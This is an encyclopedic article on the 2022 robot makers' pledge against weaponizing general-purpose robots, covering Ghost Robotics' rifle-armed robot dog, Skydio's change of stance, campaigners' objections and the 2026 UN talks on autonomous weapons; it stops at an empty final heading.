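# The 2022 robot makers' pledge against weaponizing general-purpose robots, and its critics

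## What the letter promises and why the companies wrote it

"General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized" is an open letter that six robotics companies published on 6 October 2022. The companies promised not to put weapons on their most mobile robots or help anyone else do so. Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the robot dog Spot, led the effort. The text first appeared in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*. Ghost Robotics, an American competitor that had shown a robot dog with a rifle on its back a year earlier, did not sign. Campaigners against autonomous weapons welcomed the promise but found it too narrow.

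### Robot dogs and the six signatories

A robot dog, or quadruped, is a four-legged machine that can cross ground where wheels and tracks fail. Military buyers call it a "quadrupedal unmanned ground vehicle". Spot, one such robot, can climb stairs and open doors, and it carries cameras and other sensors. A person can steer it remotely, or it can follow a route by itself. Most of its buyers are industrial companies and researchers.

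Boston Dynamics put its robot dog Spot on general sale in 2020 for just under $75,000, according to CBS News' *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics Now On Sale*. Two years later the Go1, a small robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree Robotics, cost about one twenty-fifth as much. Its price was $2,700 according to Fudzilla and around $3,000 according to NextShark's *Robot dog outfitted with machine gun in Russia*.

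ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, one of several published copies of the letter, lists all six signatories. Boston Dynamics, owned by the carmaker Hyundai, makes Spot and the humanoid robot Atlas. Unitree is based in Hangzhou. ANYbotics is a Swiss company that makes robot dogs for industrial inspection, and Agility Robotics is an American company that makes two-legged robots. Clearpath Robotics, based in Kitchener, Canada, builds autonomous vehicles. Open Robotics is best known for ROS, a free software toolkit that many developers use to build their robots.

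Clearpath had already made its own pledge in August 2014, when it declared that it would not build autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Stop Killer Robots, which reprinted the declaration in *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014), believed no company had made one like it before. Clearpath kept its military clients and named logistics, reconnaissance and search and rescue as suitable work for them. Its co-founder Ryan Gariepy later signed an open letter to the United Nations with other founders of robotics companies (Clearpath Robotics, *Clearpath Founder Signs Open Letter UN Ban Autonomous Weapons*, 2017).

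Clearpath's 2014 promise ruled out weapons that fire without a human decision, while the 2022 letter rules out weapons on general-purpose robots. A maker that mounts a rifle on a robot dog for a soldier to fire by remote control breaks the 2022 promise but not Clearpath's. An autonomous gun on a vehicle designed for war would break only Clearpath's promise. Campaigners want the law to follow the 2014 pattern and require "meaningful human control," which means that a person understands and decides each use of force.

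### What prompted the letter

Boston Dynamics had already had one public dispute over an armed Spot. In February 2021 MSCHF, an art collective in New York, mounted a paintball gun on one, placed it in a gallery among works of art and let strangers aim and fire through a phone app. MSCHF planned to pass the controls to a new random viewer every two minutes, according to The Next Web's *Boston Dynamics doesn't want you to shoot paintballs from Spot* (2021). The Art Newspaper's *Artist collective strap paintball gun to robot dog to warn public* reported that MSCHF wanted to draw attention to the robot's military potential. Boston Dynamics at first considered taking part, but backed out when it learned of the gun. The Daily Dot reported that the company suggested Spot could use a robot arm and a paintbrush instead. Boston Dynamics publicly condemned any portrayal of its technology "that promotes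 violence, harm, or intimidation". The show ended with Spot malfunctioning, according to The Conversation's *Is Spot a good dog?*.

In July 2022, a video spread of a robot dog moving around a firing range and shooting at targets with a real submachine gun on its back. A camera behind the gun's sight films whatever the gun points at. Alexander Atamanov, a Russian-born entrepreneur with a hoverbike company, had posted the video to YouTube in March. In The War Zone's *This Submachine Gun-Equipped Robot Dog Goes Full John Wick At Shooting Range*, Oliver Parken and Tyler Rogoway could not establish where Atamanov had filmed it. They found the robot extremely similar to a Unitree model that cost about $3,000, and observed that one person could now build a lethal remote-controlled robot dog for less than the price of a new Vespa scooter. Military Times named Unitree as the maker.

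Unitree replied in late July that it opposed any harmful modification of its robots and made only civilian products. In August, a little-known Russian firm exhibited a robot dog with an anti-tank rocket launcher at an arms fair. Investigative outlets soon noticed that it resembled a consumer model sold in Chinese online shops, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian RPG-Armed Robot Dog Revealed to Be Chinese Home Bot* (2022). Fudzilla identified it as a disguised Unitree Go1.

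The signatories name none of these cases. They write of "a small number of people" and their "makeshift efforts" in "recent months", which fits the videos of 2022 better than Ghost Robotics' rifle carrier, which a manufacturer had shown at an army trade fair, and much better than an art show from early 2021. *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* (Contreras, 2022) also traced the letter to videos of armed commercial robots. *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) added that some of those robots came from the signatories.

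The videos cannot be the whole cause, though. In *General purpose robots should not be weaponized*, published on Robohub in November 2022, Open Robotics described a year of discussion among the companies, so they must have started talking around the autumn of 2021, months before Atamanov posted anything. The videos probably explain the letter's timing and tone.

### The promises, clause by clause

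In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, the signatories' central promise is not to weaponize their own "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they write for advanced robotics. The signatories do not define these terms. A general-purpose robot is usually one that its maker sells for many uses rather than designs for a single task. Advanced mobility means the robot can go where earlier wheeled or tracked machines could not, for instance because it has legs. To weaponize a robot is to attach a weapon to it or to adapt its software to aim or fire one.

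Brendan Schulman, who runs policy and government relations at Boston Dynamics, explained some of the letter's terms in an IEEE Spectrum interview summarised by The American Genius. He described the robots in question as "more affordable, adaptable, accessible, and easy to operate", and defined weaponization as "any device on the robot that is designed to harm humans". That definition covers a rifle but not a camera, even one that finds targets for soldiers. Stop Killer Robots' *Robotics industry takes a stand* pointed out that same week that the pledge covers only "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots", so the signatories may still work with armies on other kinds of robots.

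The clause on software has less force for Open Robotics than it seems to. Anyone may use ROS under a permissive licence, and the organisation conceded that limiting the software's use in weapons was "difficult, if not impossible". Open Robotics can still withhold its own expertise and labour, and it promised to do that.

The companies also promise that they "will not support others" in arming the robots. Mounting a gun for a customer or writing the software to fire it would plainly be support. It is less clear whether an ordinary sale counts if the buyer adds a gun later, because the seller may know nothing about it. To address this, the companies promise to "carefully review" their customers' plans, but only "when possible", a phrase that Military Times singled out as a reason for scepticism.

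How well a company can review customers' intended uses depends on how it sells its robots. Boston Dynamics discusses those uses with prospective customers and stays in touch with them after the sale. A company that takes online orders for a $2,700 robot has little chance to do the same. In 2022, The Independent found no sign that Unitree had safeguards against weapons, only a warning that the warranty did not cover damage from "unauthorised modification".

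The companies commit only to "explore" technical features that might reduce the risk. Schulman's examples were remote identification, data logging, a way to detect what someone has mounted on the robot, and a way to disable it remotely. He was thinking of the American rule that drones must carry remote identification, which lets the aviation authority collect identifying data from them. A skilled owner might bypass any of these features, but most owners are not skilled, and a log or an identity signal would at least help investigators afterwards.

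In the rest of the letter, the companies concede that their commitment "alone is not enough" and ask policymakers to prohibit misuse of the robots. By June 2024 Boston Dynamics had helped bring bills before three American state legislatures, according to IoT World Today's *Boston Dynamics' Brendan Schulman on AI-enabled Robot Ethics* (2024). The companies also ask everyone in robotics, including users, to pledge not to "build, authorize, support, or enable the attachment of weaponry". The letter does not provide for inspections or penalties, so a signatory that broke its pledge would be accountable only to the public and the other five signatories.

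### The argument from access and trust

The companies' argument is about adding weapons to robots that combine three features: a person can operate them from a distance or leave them to operate themselves, almost anyone can buy them, and they can reach the places where people live and work. Armed robots were not new in 2022, since armies had long flown armed drones.

In November 2020, an operator more than a thousand miles away used a machine gun in a parked vehicle to kill the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Military Times cited the killing as proof that armed ground robots were nothing new. But the attack was the work of Israel's foreign intelligence service, and the vehicle had to wait beside a road that Fakhrizadeh was expected to use. A cheap legged robot, if armed, could let a private person carry out a similar attack, and it could climb stairs to reach the victim at home.

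The other half of the argument is about trust. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told Axios that for society to accept the technology, "the public needs to know they can trust it". NDTV reported that when the company put Spot on sale in 2020, Michael Perry, its vice president for business development, called trust "the key goal" and mentioned a customer the company had turned away for wanting Spot in a haunted house.

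No company can protect that trust alone, because the public does not distinguish robot dogs by maker. NextShark noted that the person who made Atamanov's video famous on Twitter linked it to Boston Dynamics' dancing robots, and other users had to point to Unitree as the maker. Distrust also costs companies money. *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech* (Ventresca, 2022) recounts that New York's police gave up a $94,000 lease on an unarmed Spot in 2021 after a public outcry over privacy and heavy-handed policing. An outcry over an armed robot could do far more harm to sales across the industry.

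The signatories thus have a commercial motive, and Gizmodo's *Boston Dynamics Promises Not to Make a Robocop* dismissed the letter as self-protection that lost them no business. The motive does not make their argument wrong, but it suggests that the promise will hold best at companies with mostly civilian customers.

### How Boston Dynamics applies the promise

Boston Dynamics has barred weapons since it launched Spot commercially in 2020, Seitz reported in *Boston Dynamics, which makes a robot dog you can put a gun*. The December 2025 version of the company's *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) prohibits customers from using the robot to harm or intimidate a person or animal, or using it "as a weapon, or to enable any weapon". A buyer who does so loses the warranty and the contract's protection against claims for indirect losses. The software licence ends immediately, and the company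 may disable some or all of the robot's functions. American police forces must also publish a policy on their use of Spot before they receive it, and that policy should address weaponization.

A lease gives the company more control than a sale, since it still owns the robot. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023; also in a December 2025 version) lets it inspect the robot on ten days' written notice and, after a material breach, cancel the lease and repossess the robot wherever it is. Whether Spot is sold or leased, Boston Dynamics can use its powers only if it finds out about the weapon.

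Boston Dynamics accepts armies and police as customers. Its robot Spot is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications, and in a post that accompanied the letter the company offered it to armies and police for work such as inspecting unexploded bombs and suspicious packages. The company's ethical principles allow government customers on the same terms as everyone else, which rule out partnering with anyone who wants its robots as "weapons or autonomous targeting systems".

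Some permitted work comes close to the use of force. The French army tested Spot for reconnaissance in combat, according to Vice's *Robot Dog Maker Boston Dynamics Pledges Not to Let Its Robots*. Gizmodo asked whether police would violate the company's principles if Spot opened a door and officers then shot an innocent man behind it. Boston Dynamics did not answer directly and referred the reporter to its blog post.

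### The sentence on "existing technologies"

Immediately after the pledge, the companies write that they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states and their agencies "use to defend themselves and uphold their laws". Readers have understood this sentence in different ways.

The companies may mean only that they decline to criticise the weapons that armies and police already have. Ventresca, writing in Fortune, took them to mean that they "still see a use" for weaponized robots, "just not by private citizens and companies". The American Genius went further and concluded that the six companies condone the armed use of their own products by police and soldiers.

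The wording favours the narrower reading. Taking no issue with something means not objecting to it, which falls short of approval. The sentence concerns technologies that states already "use", and in 2022 armed robot dogs were, as far as the public knew, experiments and trade-fair exhibits. The pledge itself has no exception for governments, since the "others" whom the companies will not support can be anyone, and this rules out The American Genius's version. Boston Dynamics also settled the matter for its own products when a spokesperson told Vice that it would not weaponize "any of our robots, period".

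Fortune's reading still has some support. States had armed drones and other armed machines by 2022, and the signatories don't object to those. Their worries about "untrustworthy people" and makeshift weapons concern private misuse. Vice called the sentence a hedge, and it is one, because the companies attach no date to the word "existing". Once an army has adopted an armed robot dog, a supplier could call that existing technology too.

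The companies' reasons for the pledge leave unclear how far it should restrict their dealings with armies. The danger of weapons on open sale hardly applies to robots that soldiers keep under guard, but an armed robot dog could damage public trust no matter who uses it. As written, the pledge forbids signatories from knowingly helping an army arm its robots, though a company that sold an army the same robots without asking what they were for could still cite the words "when possible" in its defense.

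## The case for arming robots: Ghost Robotics and other defence suppliers

Ghost Robotics sells mainly to armed forces, and the letter is least clear about these customers. Avik De and Gavin Kenneally founded the Philadelphia company in 2015, after meeting as doctoral students at the University of Pennsylvania. Their first contract came from the US Navy's special-warfare command, according to *In the GRASP of Death* (2026), an article in 34th Street Magazine, a student publication at the university. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Ghost had shipped more than 200 robots to over 25 national-security customers by May 2022. Each robot cost about $150,000, twice the launch price of Spot and more than fifty times that of Unitree's Go1. Ghost has since shipped more than 1,000 robots in total, according to its *Robots Are Only Useful If They Live Up To Their Potential*. In July 2024 LIG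 Nex1, a South Korean maker of missiles and radar, bought a 60% stake in the company for $240 million.

### The Vision 60 and its rifle

In October 2021, Ghost exhibited its main product, a robot dog called the Vision 60, with a rifle on its back at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army in Washington. SWORD International, a Nevada gunmaker also known as SWORD Defense, supplied the 6.5mm Special Purpose Unmanned Rifle (SPUR). The company says the rifle can fire precisely at a range of 1,200 metres (SWORD Defense, 2021). For aiming, it has a 30-fold zoom and a thermal camera that works in the dark, according to Slashdot's *They're Putting Guns on Robot Dogs Now*.

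A soldier aims and fires SPUR from a control station over an encrypted wireless link. *US military may get a dog-like robot armed with a sniper rifle* (2021) quoted Jiren Parikh, then Ghost's chief executive, as saying "there is no autonomy or AI" in the weapon. The robot carrying it has a little autonomy, but Ghost told Popular Science that this extended only to avoiding obstacles and following a set route (*Ghost Robotics now makes a lethal robot dog*).

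Parikh complained that the same show had many armed vehicles on wheels and tracks, but his drew the attention. He blamed the robot's resemblance to an animal and decades of science fiction. The Conversation's *Gun-toting robo-dogs look like a dystopian nightmare* supports him on the facts, noting that a remote operator fully controls the machine, as with most drones, and that people project a dog's independence onto it. But legs also make the robot more mobile. Parikh said customers chose the Vision 60 because it could cross difficult ground to reach a good firing position, and it can climb stairs. The six signatories cite the same mobility as a reason to keep weapons off such robots.

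### Ghost's position before and after the letter

Parikh, who died in March 2022, had stated Ghost's policy before the letter existed. He told TechCrunch that the company did not make the payloads customers mount on its robots and was "not going to dictate to our government customers how they use the robots". Ghost did restrict its sales to the United States and allied governments, and it did not ship to Russia or China despite many enquiries from both. Seitz contrasted these remarks with the letter in October 2022, but they were not a reply to it.

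Kenneally succeeded him, and under his leadership Ghost Robotics replied to the pledge in an unsigned web page, *Robots in the Real World*. The page mentions events of 2024, so Ghost wrote it more than a year after the letter. The company "applauds the spirit" of the pledge but calls it ambiguous because it doesn't define "general purpose". However, a vague term can still have clear cases, and the Vision 60 looks like one, because Ghost promotes it on the same page for earthquake relief, radiation surveys and firefighting.

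Kenneally was more direct in a 2026 statement to 34th Street Magazine, writing that supporting American and allied governments "may mean weaponized payloads on the robots".

Ghost seldom mentions weapons when it addresses a wider public, though its display at the 2021 show listed "lethality" among the robot's uses. In written testimony to a US House subcommittee two years later, Kenneally described perimeter patrols at eight Air Force bases and proposed using robots at the border to detect fentanyl and find migrants at risk of heat stroke. He said the robot had 22 pounds of spare carrying capacity but did not mention guns. Ghost Robotics' *Advancing Missions with Advanced Technology* features a robot arm, cameras and other sensors as payloads. Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 156* (2026) billed a podcast interview with Kenneally that May as a talk about "rugged robots for dangerous missions"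 in defence, security and public safety.

Ghost promotes armed robots to military buyers. In *Philly weaponized robotics firm is in hiding*, the independent journalist Poulson describes a stylised company video in which a Vision 60 uses a rifle to quickly kill two armed men. The video resurfaced in 2025 around a special-operations conference that Ghost attended. Poulson reports in *A Philadelphia company's obscured support for killing Palestinians with autonomous flying bombs* that Ghost also advertises itself as the exclusive American reseller of the Rooster, an Israeli drone now offered with a 300-gram explosive charge. Reselling such a drone makes it harder for Parikh to maintain that Ghost only supplies the platform.

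### Robots in place of soldiers

Ghost's most frequent argument is that a robot can take a soldier's place in danger. "The first person through the door experiences the vast majority of the casualties," Kenneally told Roaten in *Ghost Robotics unveils new robotic arm for UGV*. He would rather "let the robot get shot at". The US Army has the same aim. *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (Judson, 2023) quotes the slogan "We should never again trade blood for first contact."

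But Kenneally was promoting a robot arm that opens doors, and he wanted the robot to provide "situational awareness" inside the room, which an unarmed robot can do. Popular Science gives a separate argument for adding a gun. An armed robot could lie in ambush somewhere soldiers cannot easily reach, or draw enemy fire while they move to better positions. The same article also notes that an enemy might jam the robot's radio link or feed it false information, making it a liability to the squad.

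The argument also covers only lives on the side using the robots. An operator who is in no danger can wait before shooting, which might spare a civilian in the room. But a commander might also order more raids if they no longer put soldiers at risk. It is unknown which effect would be larger, and the suppliers offer no evidence.

### Who should set the limits

Ghost's main reply to the signatories is that policy on such robots is so important in a democracy that it should be set "by the elected government and not by individual companies".

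Daniel Koditschek, an engineering professor at Penn, has come to accept much of this view. Ghost built its robots on technology from his laboratory. In 2021 he published an open letter demanding that the company delete every reference to the lab, because its work "corrupts the very aims and nature of robotics research". By 2026 he was "quite comfortable with the Ghost Robotics position". He told 34th Street Magazine that a robot maker, like a car company, cannot direct what military laboratories do with its machines. He remains horrified by the use of robots in war, and expects "the voice of democracy" to be decisive.

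The comparison with cars suits a company that sells a plain vehicle and has no further involvement, but it suits Ghost less well, since Ghost took an armed robot to a trade show in partnership with a gunmaker. The argument from democracy also has a gap, because a company that declines to arm its robots does not overrule anyone. The government can buy from another supplier, and the signatories themselves asked lawmakers to act. Ghost also tries to influence policy. It hired Washington lobbyists in April 2022, to get the word out as Kenneally put it, and promises to help officials and scholars shape the rules.

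A more practical worry is whether the government is maintaining its own checks. 34th Street Magazine reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force as "potential roadblocks", and the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm lost almost 90% of its staff. When the magazine asked Koditschek whether researchers must step in if the government will not hold itself accountable, he had no answer.

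The argument is weaker still for sales to allies, because the State Department can block an export but American voters have little say over how a robot is used once it is abroad. Poulson cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that Israel's military had bought at least four Vision 60s, and 34th Street Magazine describes a 2023 Israeli television segment in which the robots fire assault rifles. Ghost left its premises at Penn in January 2025, after months of protest over its connection to Israel.

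### Adam Bry's argument against red lines

Skydio, the largest American drone maker, once held a position close to Boston Dynamics's. "We will not put weapons on our drones," it said in a set of principles in July 2020. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said in The Verge's interview *Skydio CEO Adam Bry on why Silicon Valley shouldn’t draw red lines* that he had "gotten some things wrong" on this subject. By then the US Army had experimented with dropping grenades from Skydio's drones. Some people at the company wanted to stop the experiments, but Bry thought the decision was not Skydio's to make.

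Like Ghost, he trusts soldiers, who risk their lives and answer to elected leaders, over engineers in a Silicon Valley office. He also argues from what economists call adverse selection, in which a rule drives away the people it was least needed for. If a company's terms forbid arming its drones, the American military will probably comply because its lawyers read the terms, and it may not buy the drones at all. Terrorists and hostile states will ignore the terms and buy or hack the drones anyway. The ban therefore restrains only responsible users, and a company that tries to avoid doing wrong ends up, in his words, "on the wrong side of moral questions".

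This is a good argument against relying on contract terms alone, but a weaker one against refusing to help. The interviewer, Nilay Patel, put it to Bry that deciding how a drone is used is different from building the capability. A terrorist who ignores a contract still cannot use targeting software that the company never wrote. The technical safeguards that the signatories promised to explore are likewise meant for buyers who disregard the terms. Bry's reasoning also assumes that soldiers would go without if Skydio refused, but another supplier might well take the order.

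DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) calls Bry's position intellectually defensible but also self-serving, since it removes every constraint on what a defence contractor may build. Skydio's 2020 principles were still on its website at the time. They also oppose "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems", and Bry did not disown that part. If companies should not draw red lines, it is hard to see why Skydio should keep this one.

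Other robotics companies have moved towards defence work. Exyn, another Penn spin-off, makes software for autonomous drones and used to say on its website that it did not support weaponizing them. By late March 2026 the page was no longer accessible, and an Exyn subsidiary called Range was advertising its part in "the future of robotic warfare". Exyn's chief operating officer told 34th Street Magazine that the policy had not really changed and that weaponization was "not something that we're pursuing".

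### The appeal to rivals

Both companies point to China. Bry describes a technology race and says American troops should have the best equipment. Ghost cites videos of the Chinese army testing armed robots from Unitree, which signed the pledge. Michael Horowitz, a Penn professor who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon in 2023 and 2024, says the United States "has really been behind" in cheap strike weapons built with commercial manufacturing.

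The videos show that one country's restraint will not keep guns off robot dogs everywhere, but not that an armed robot dog is worth having or that the best answer to one is another. Horowitz is concerned with low-cost systems, and a robot that costs $150,000 before extras is an odd remedy. Croxton (2026) similarly writes in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* that many American ground robots are more complicated than the "attritable" ones (cheap enough to lose) that Ukraine buys.

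### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Ghost says rules for armed robots already exist, citing Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Kenneally told 34th Street Magazine that his robot's chain of command "starts—and ends—with people". The magazine adds that current regulations prohibit weapons from firing with true autonomy. Press coverage of SPUR in 2021 similarly reported that Pentagon policy placed every robotic weapon under a human operator.

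The directive is looser than that. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not set one level for all weapons. A person does not have to approve each shot. A semi-autonomous weapon, as the directive defines it, may attack a group of targets once an operator has selected the group. The military may also develop autonomous weapon systems, though most kinds need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

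SWORD says that SPUR cannot act without a human in the loop. This is stricter than the directive requires, so a later version of SPUR could give the software a larger role and still comply. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, an internal order, without a vote in Congress. The directive does not bind allied armies or the private owners whose makeshift weapons alarmed the signatories.

### Armed robot dogs in American service

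In January 2022, Parikh told Neumann in *Give a dog a gun* that he expected armed robot dogs to be "primarily" for special forces and years away from official approval. He thought people would get used to them, as they had to Reaper drones. His timetable has held up well. In July 2023, the US Army was still only exploring how the Vision 60 might carry a new infantry rifle (Roaten, 2023).

The next year Marine special-operations forces evaluated two Vision 60s fitted with guns. *Rifle-Armed Robot Dogs Now Being Tested By Marine Special Operators* (Altman and Parken, 2024) established that the weapon was SENTRY, a system from Onyx Industries, though some later accounts call it SPUR. SENTRY automates more than SPUR did in 2021. Its software scans for people, vehicles and drones, locks on to them and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire.

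An Onyx executive said the Marines were using the robots for tunnel work and perimeter security. The Marine command corrected this the next day, saying that it was evaluating the robot, that weapons were one of many possible payloads, and that it was "not fielding this capability at this time". The executive also mentioned experiments with SENTRY at Dyess Air Force Base in Texas.

In August 2024 the Army's 10th Mountain Division tried an M16 rifle on the Vision 60, and Futurism reported Army tests of rifle-equipped robot dogs at a site in the Middle East. None of these trials amounts to adoption, which normally starts with a requirement, a formal statement that the military needs a certain kind of equipment. In December 2025 Kenneally told Roaten that there was still no requirement for robot dogs, armed or unarmed, although he expected new money in 2026 under a contract with an Army research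 command. Croxton reported in November 2026 that the Pentagon was turning towards ground robots. That may improve Ghost's prospects, but it is not in itself a decision to buy robot dogs or to arm them.

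## The case that the pledge is too weak: campaigners against autonomous weapons and armed police robots

Ghost Robotics and Skydio object that robot makers should not tell armies how to use their machines. Civil-liberties groups and campaigners against autonomous weapons, by contrast, think the six signatories promised too little and that only governments can supply the rest.

### Robots and companies outside the pledge

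Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, responded the week the letter came out. Catherine Connolly, who wrote the response, called the letter "an important further development" and took it as a sign that technology companies see autonomous weapons as a danger to robotics itself. Her main objection was that the companies had promised nothing about other kinds of robot.

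In 2016, police in Dallas fixed explosives to a wheeled bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman during a mass shooting. The ACLU of Florida, a branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, later called this the first and only time a robot had been used for deadly force in the United States. The pledge would not have covered this robot, which had one main job and could not go anywhere that earlier machines couldn't, so a signatory could have helped the police arm it without breaking the pledge.

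Connolly also pointed to Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics. Another Hyundai subsidiary, Hyundai Rotem, was developing a "multi-legged walking defense robot" that would combine "unmanned weapon systems and advanced autonomous technologies" for counter-terrorism missions. The press release described another Rotem military robot, with legs and wheels, as "based on Spot". Connolly dated Hyundai's purchase of Boston Dynamics to 2022, but Hyundai completed it in June 2021, so it had owned both companies for more than a year when Boston Dynamics signed the pledge.

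None of this shows that Boston Dynamics broke its word. Hyundai Rotem did not sign the letter, and a subsidiary cannot make promises for its parent. The words "based on Spot" are more awkward, because they could mean either that Rotem copied the general design or that Boston Dynamics supplied technology. The pledge would forbid Boston Dynamics to supply its software for an armed robot, but Connolly did not claim that the Spot-based machine carried a weapon. The signatories' own argument about trust still applies, because people who cannot tell one maker's robot dog from another's are unlikely to distinguish between two branches of Hyundai.

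### Unarmed robots that work with armed people

Vice objected that "even if the robot isn't weaponized itself, it can still help kill people," citing the French army's trial of Spot as a scout. Connolly quoted a similar point from James Vincent of The Verge, that the letter left robots free to do surveillance and reconnaissance alongside soldiers or police. People steered an unarmed Spot remotely in both the French trial and the New York police's trial.

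US military funding paid for almost all of Boston Dynamics' early development. The Army hoped the company's larger robots could carry equipment for infantry, but gave up on them because they were too noisy, and the company turned to commercial customers. Boston Dynamics also worked on its humanoid robot Atlas with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which wanted a machine for disaster response. Vice wrote that it was easy to imagine either Spot or Atlas leading to combat uses "just shy of being 'weaponized'".

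This history shows that unarmed legged robots are useful to armies, but not that the company means to add guns. The objection would also apply to trucks, radios and binoculars, which help soldiers kill, yet few people would accuse a binocular maker of arming anyone. A scouting robot can even prevent a death, if it shows officers outside a door that the man behind it is unarmed. The objection is stronger when a robot finds targets for a weapon. Boston Dynamics' own ethical principles exclude "autonomous targeting systems", but the joint letter has no such clause, so the other five companies have not made the same promise.

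Police robots raise a further worry, because a robot can watch or frighten people without hurting anyone. The letter warns that untrustworthy people could use robots "to invade civil rights", but its pledge deals only with weapons. Police use has grown since New York gave up its Spot in 2021. In November 2025, *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) described Spot as close to normal equipment.

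ICE, the US immigration-enforcement agency, may be the next to buy Boston Dynamics robots. In August 2026 it listed a plan to spend $1 million to $2 million on them without inviting competing bids, enough for perhaps ten to twenty at the price in Kelly's title. The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026) stressed that the listing was a forecast and not yet a contract. The agency wants the robots for "inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment", according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026). The pledge allows all of these uses. Boston Dynamics' terms of sale are stricter and forbid customers to intimidate people with Spot, but the company itself would have to decide whether using a robot dog at an immigration raid counts as intimidation.

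### Which machine carries the weapon, and who decides to fire

The letter and the campaign for a treaty overlap only in part. The signatories restrict which machines may carry a weapon. The treaty talks are about whether a weapon, on any machine, can attack "without requiring separate human authorization for each attack", as The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* puts it. Connolly blurred this difference when she welcomed the letter as a warning about autonomy in weapons, since the signatories object just as much to an armed robot that a person steers and fires.

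Four cases show where the two approaches differ. States have not agreed on a treaty, so the last column is based on the kind campaigners want, which would require meaningful human control over each use of force.

| Case | Does the pledge forbid it? | Would the treaty forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| A remotely fired rifle on a general-purpose robot dog | Yes, if a signatory arms the robot or knowingly helps | No, because a person chooses the target and fires |
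| An unarmed Spot scouting for police | No | No |
| An armed military robot from a signatory's sister company | No, unless the signatory contributes its own robots or software | Only if the robot selects and attacks targets itself |
| A fixed gun that selects its own targets | No | Yes, at least if it shoots at people |

A software update could remove the operator who decides whether to fire a gun system like SENTRY, which the American Marines tried. The rifle could then go from legal to illegal under the treaty without any visible change. The pledge is easier to check, because anyone can see a gun on a robot dog, but an outsider can hardly tell from a video whether a person or a program fired it.

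The treaty would not cover police use of Spot for scouting, because Spot carries no weapon and the Geneva talks concern the law of armed conflict, which does not govern ordinary policing. Because of that limit, the treaty might not cover even a police robot that chose its own targets. Domestic law can restrict police robots more broadly. For example, a Massachusetts bill supported by the ACLU of Massachusetts would generally require police to get a warrant before a robot enters private property.

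Whether the treaty would allow the sister company's robot depends on what its makers have automated. Rotem's "advanced autonomous technologies" might select targets or only help the robot walk. A robot that walks by itself while a soldier aims and fires would be lawful under the treaty.

Campaigners worry most about fixed guns, which the letter does not cover. Clearpath's 2014 promise rules them out, as does Boston Dynamics' commitment not to weaponize any of its robots, but the other four signatories made no such promise in the letter. Vice complained that the signatories' sentence on "existing technologies" exempts weapons such as Israel's "AI-powered turrets", which fire sponge-tipped bullets. A treaty would cover those turrets only if they choose their own targets, which Vice did not discuss.

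A treaty would not simply be a stronger version of the pledge, because an army could obey it and still send out robot dogs with rifles, as long as a person decided on every shot.

### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of arms. On 25 August 2026, the heads of the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross, António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly urged them to adopt binding rules. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines targeting humans autonomously. They asked for bans on some systems and restrictions on others, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). Under such rules, a gun that autonomously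 targets people would be banned, but one that shoots down incoming rockets might remain legal, with limits.

Guterres and Spoljaric called the convention's November conference in Geneva "the clearest path available" to such rules. Before it met, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that countries start negotiating the rules. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations talked informally instead. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines.

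*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement by member states to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons. Government experts are due to report in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, so it could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines.

Reports agree that Russia and the United States resisted binding rules. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) adds Israel. Stanciuc repeats a longer list that two EU diplomats gave Politico, which includes the United States, Israel, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey. South Korean companies own Boston Dynamics and a majority of Ghost Robotics. France and Germany took positions in between, with France asking for a partly binding document. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened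 their demands in the last hours because they feared getting nothing.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome of the UN talks a "significant achievement", though she conceded that it might be seen less favorably. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The campaign's description fits the agreed text better. The experts now have a task and a date, but the countries that resisted gave up very little, and each can still block a treaty in 2028. Until then, the United States can keep relying on its own Directive 3000.09, which requires less than campaigners want.

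Delay matters more if such weapons are already in use, and accounts differ on whether they are. As of August, the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any use on the battlefield. Activists at the November talks said that armed drones able to strike on their own had already been used in combat in a few places.

### Laws on armed police robots

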